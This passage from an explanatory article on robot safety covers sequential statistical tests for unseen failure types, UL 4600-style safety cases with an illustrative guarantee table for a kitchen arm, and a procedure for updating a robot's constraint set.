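That bound holds only if the company decides in advance how many events to collect. A team that checks the result after every test and stops when it looks good may simply have stopped at a lucky moment. Li, Hays and colleagues' method allows for this. To show that fewer than 5% of future tests would reveal a new type of failure, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against new failures. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

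$$1+\lambda(u-Z),$$

where $u=0.05$, $Z$ is 1 if the test reveals a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. While the true chance is 5% or more, the gambler doesn't gain on average. By Ville's inequality, which also appears in the proof for CORE, the gambler then has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler does reach $20, the team can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 5%.

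With $\lambda=1$, each test without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 such tests in a row are enough. A new failure multiplies it by 0.05, which cancels the gains from about 61 tests. The published method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so new failures found early have less effect.

The researchers tried it on records of coding agents, not robots. With 538 categories of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than 10% of future sessions would contain a new category. At two minutes a trial, a robot would need about 100 hours to run that many trials. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing reasoning to machine-learning systems that process sensor data, and also counts situations that a system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

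These methods depend on what counts as a new type. Defining types narrowly, such as "broke a wine glass with the forearm" instead of "broke a glass", means more types will appear only once in the log, which raises the estimate. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest a practical definition that counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. For a robot, those fixes would include the constraints added after earlier events.

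The estimate treats all new types alike, so a scratched table counts as much as a scalded child. It also assumes that future events come from the same conditions as the log, so it would no longer be valid if the robots moved from offices to homes with toddlers. A robot that carries water over a laptop without spilling any may leave no entry in the log, so someone should also review a random sample of ordinary runs.

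### Writing the guarantee down

A buyer or regulator needs to know what a guarantee covers. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application and environment. The standard grew out of work on self-driving cars, but according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it also covers machines used in mining, agriculture and maintenance. UL expects later standards to adapt it to specialised products.

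*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe the case's form. The following statement is therefore a suggestion. It describes an imaginary kitchen arm, and its figures are illustrative.

| Part of the statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Listed hazards | The arm stays at least 3 cm from every obstacle in its map. It keeps a filled cup within 15° of upright and out of the space above any laptop or power strip it has recognised. |
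| Guarded parts | The guarantee covers every link, the gripper and a rigid held object up to 20 cm long. It does not cover cords or cloths hanging from the gripper. |
| Perception assumptions | The cameras detect every obstacle before the arm comes within 30 cm of it and measure its position to within 1 cm. Clear glass does not meet this assumption. |
| Update rate | The map updates 40 times a second, and the guarantee assumes that no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 m/s. Recognising a new laptop can take 4 seconds, during which it has no protection from spills. |
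| Fallback | If no command satisfies the constraints, the arm stops within a second without spilling and holds the cup until a person takes it. |
| Tested conditions | In 300 trials, each in a different kitchen scene, the arm broke no listed constraint. Of 40 hazards that the designers had not seen, 29 had an adequate constraint in time. |
| Exclusions | The guarantee does not cover hot surfaces, tangled cords or any other hazard missing from the first row. |

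The figures must be consistent with each other. Suppose the filter keeps the arm 5 cm from each obstacle's measured position. Of that, 1 cm covers measurement error and another 1 cm, calculated with Safari and Hoagg's formula, covers movement between updates. This leaves the 3 cm in the first row. A reaching hand can move at 1 m/s, five times the assumed limit of 0.2 m/s, so to protect people the arm would also need limits on contact force.

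The statement should also identify the kind of evidence behind each claim. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and lists omitted constraints among the causes of unsafe behaviour. In the example, the 3 cm clearance can be a formal guarantee, because a proof shows that the arm keeps this distance if the assumptions hold. Agarwal and Raghunathan limited their formal claim in this way. The 300 clean trials are statistical evidence that the arm breaks its listed constraints in less than 1% of similar scenes.

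The robot had no adequate protection against 11 of the 40 unseen hazards, and a buyer should probably care about this result most. If the 40 hazards are a fair sample, the 95% interval for the share of unseen hazards with adequate protection is about 56% to 85%.

### Updating the constraint set

Even a good safety case doesn't rule out losses. Philip Koopman, a main author of UL 4600, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low rate of losses, not zero. The standard therefore relies on feedback from use. Companies track safety performance indicators, which show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For the kitchen arm, these could include how often a person has to intervene and how often the cameras first detect an obstacle only when it is less than 30 cm away.

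A company could update a robot's constraint set in five steps:

1. Log every surprise, including unexpected contacts, near misses, interventions by users and moments when the filter found no permitted command. The record should include the camera images, the constraint set at the time and the value of each $h$.
2. Find out whether the cause was an unmodelled object, a missing rule, a stale constraint or an unguarded part of the arm. If $h$ fell below zero, the filter failed to enforce a constraint it had.
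3. Write the new constraint and replay the recorded event to check that the constraint would have prevented the harm. Then try variations with other objects and positions, so that it doesn't protect only one particular glass.
4. Test it together with the existing constraints, including in scenes where the robot should act normally.
5. Release it to a few robots, watch the indicators, and restrict the task in the meantime if the hazard is serious, as Waymo did with freeway driving.

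The fourth step can reveal conflicts that nobody would notice by reading the rules one at a time. Suppose a robot has to pass through a gap 1 m wide between a hob and a shelf of glasses. An existing rule keeps it 50 cm from the glasses, and after an accident the company adds a rule to stay 60 cm from the hob. Together the rules require 1.1 m, so the robot can no longer get through. A robot already standing in the gap would be outside its safe set when the update arrived. Adding one constraint to 40 existing ones creates 40 new pairs and 780 new groups of three, so a program has to do most of the checking. The program should also check that the new rule leaves every fallback usable.

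The old test results don't automatically apply once the new constraint is added. If the constraint changes the arm's path around a laptop, the arm may now pass close to a glass that it used to stay clear of, and the 300 clean trials did not test that path. The company should repeat the trials that the change could affect and put the new figures in the guarantee statement.
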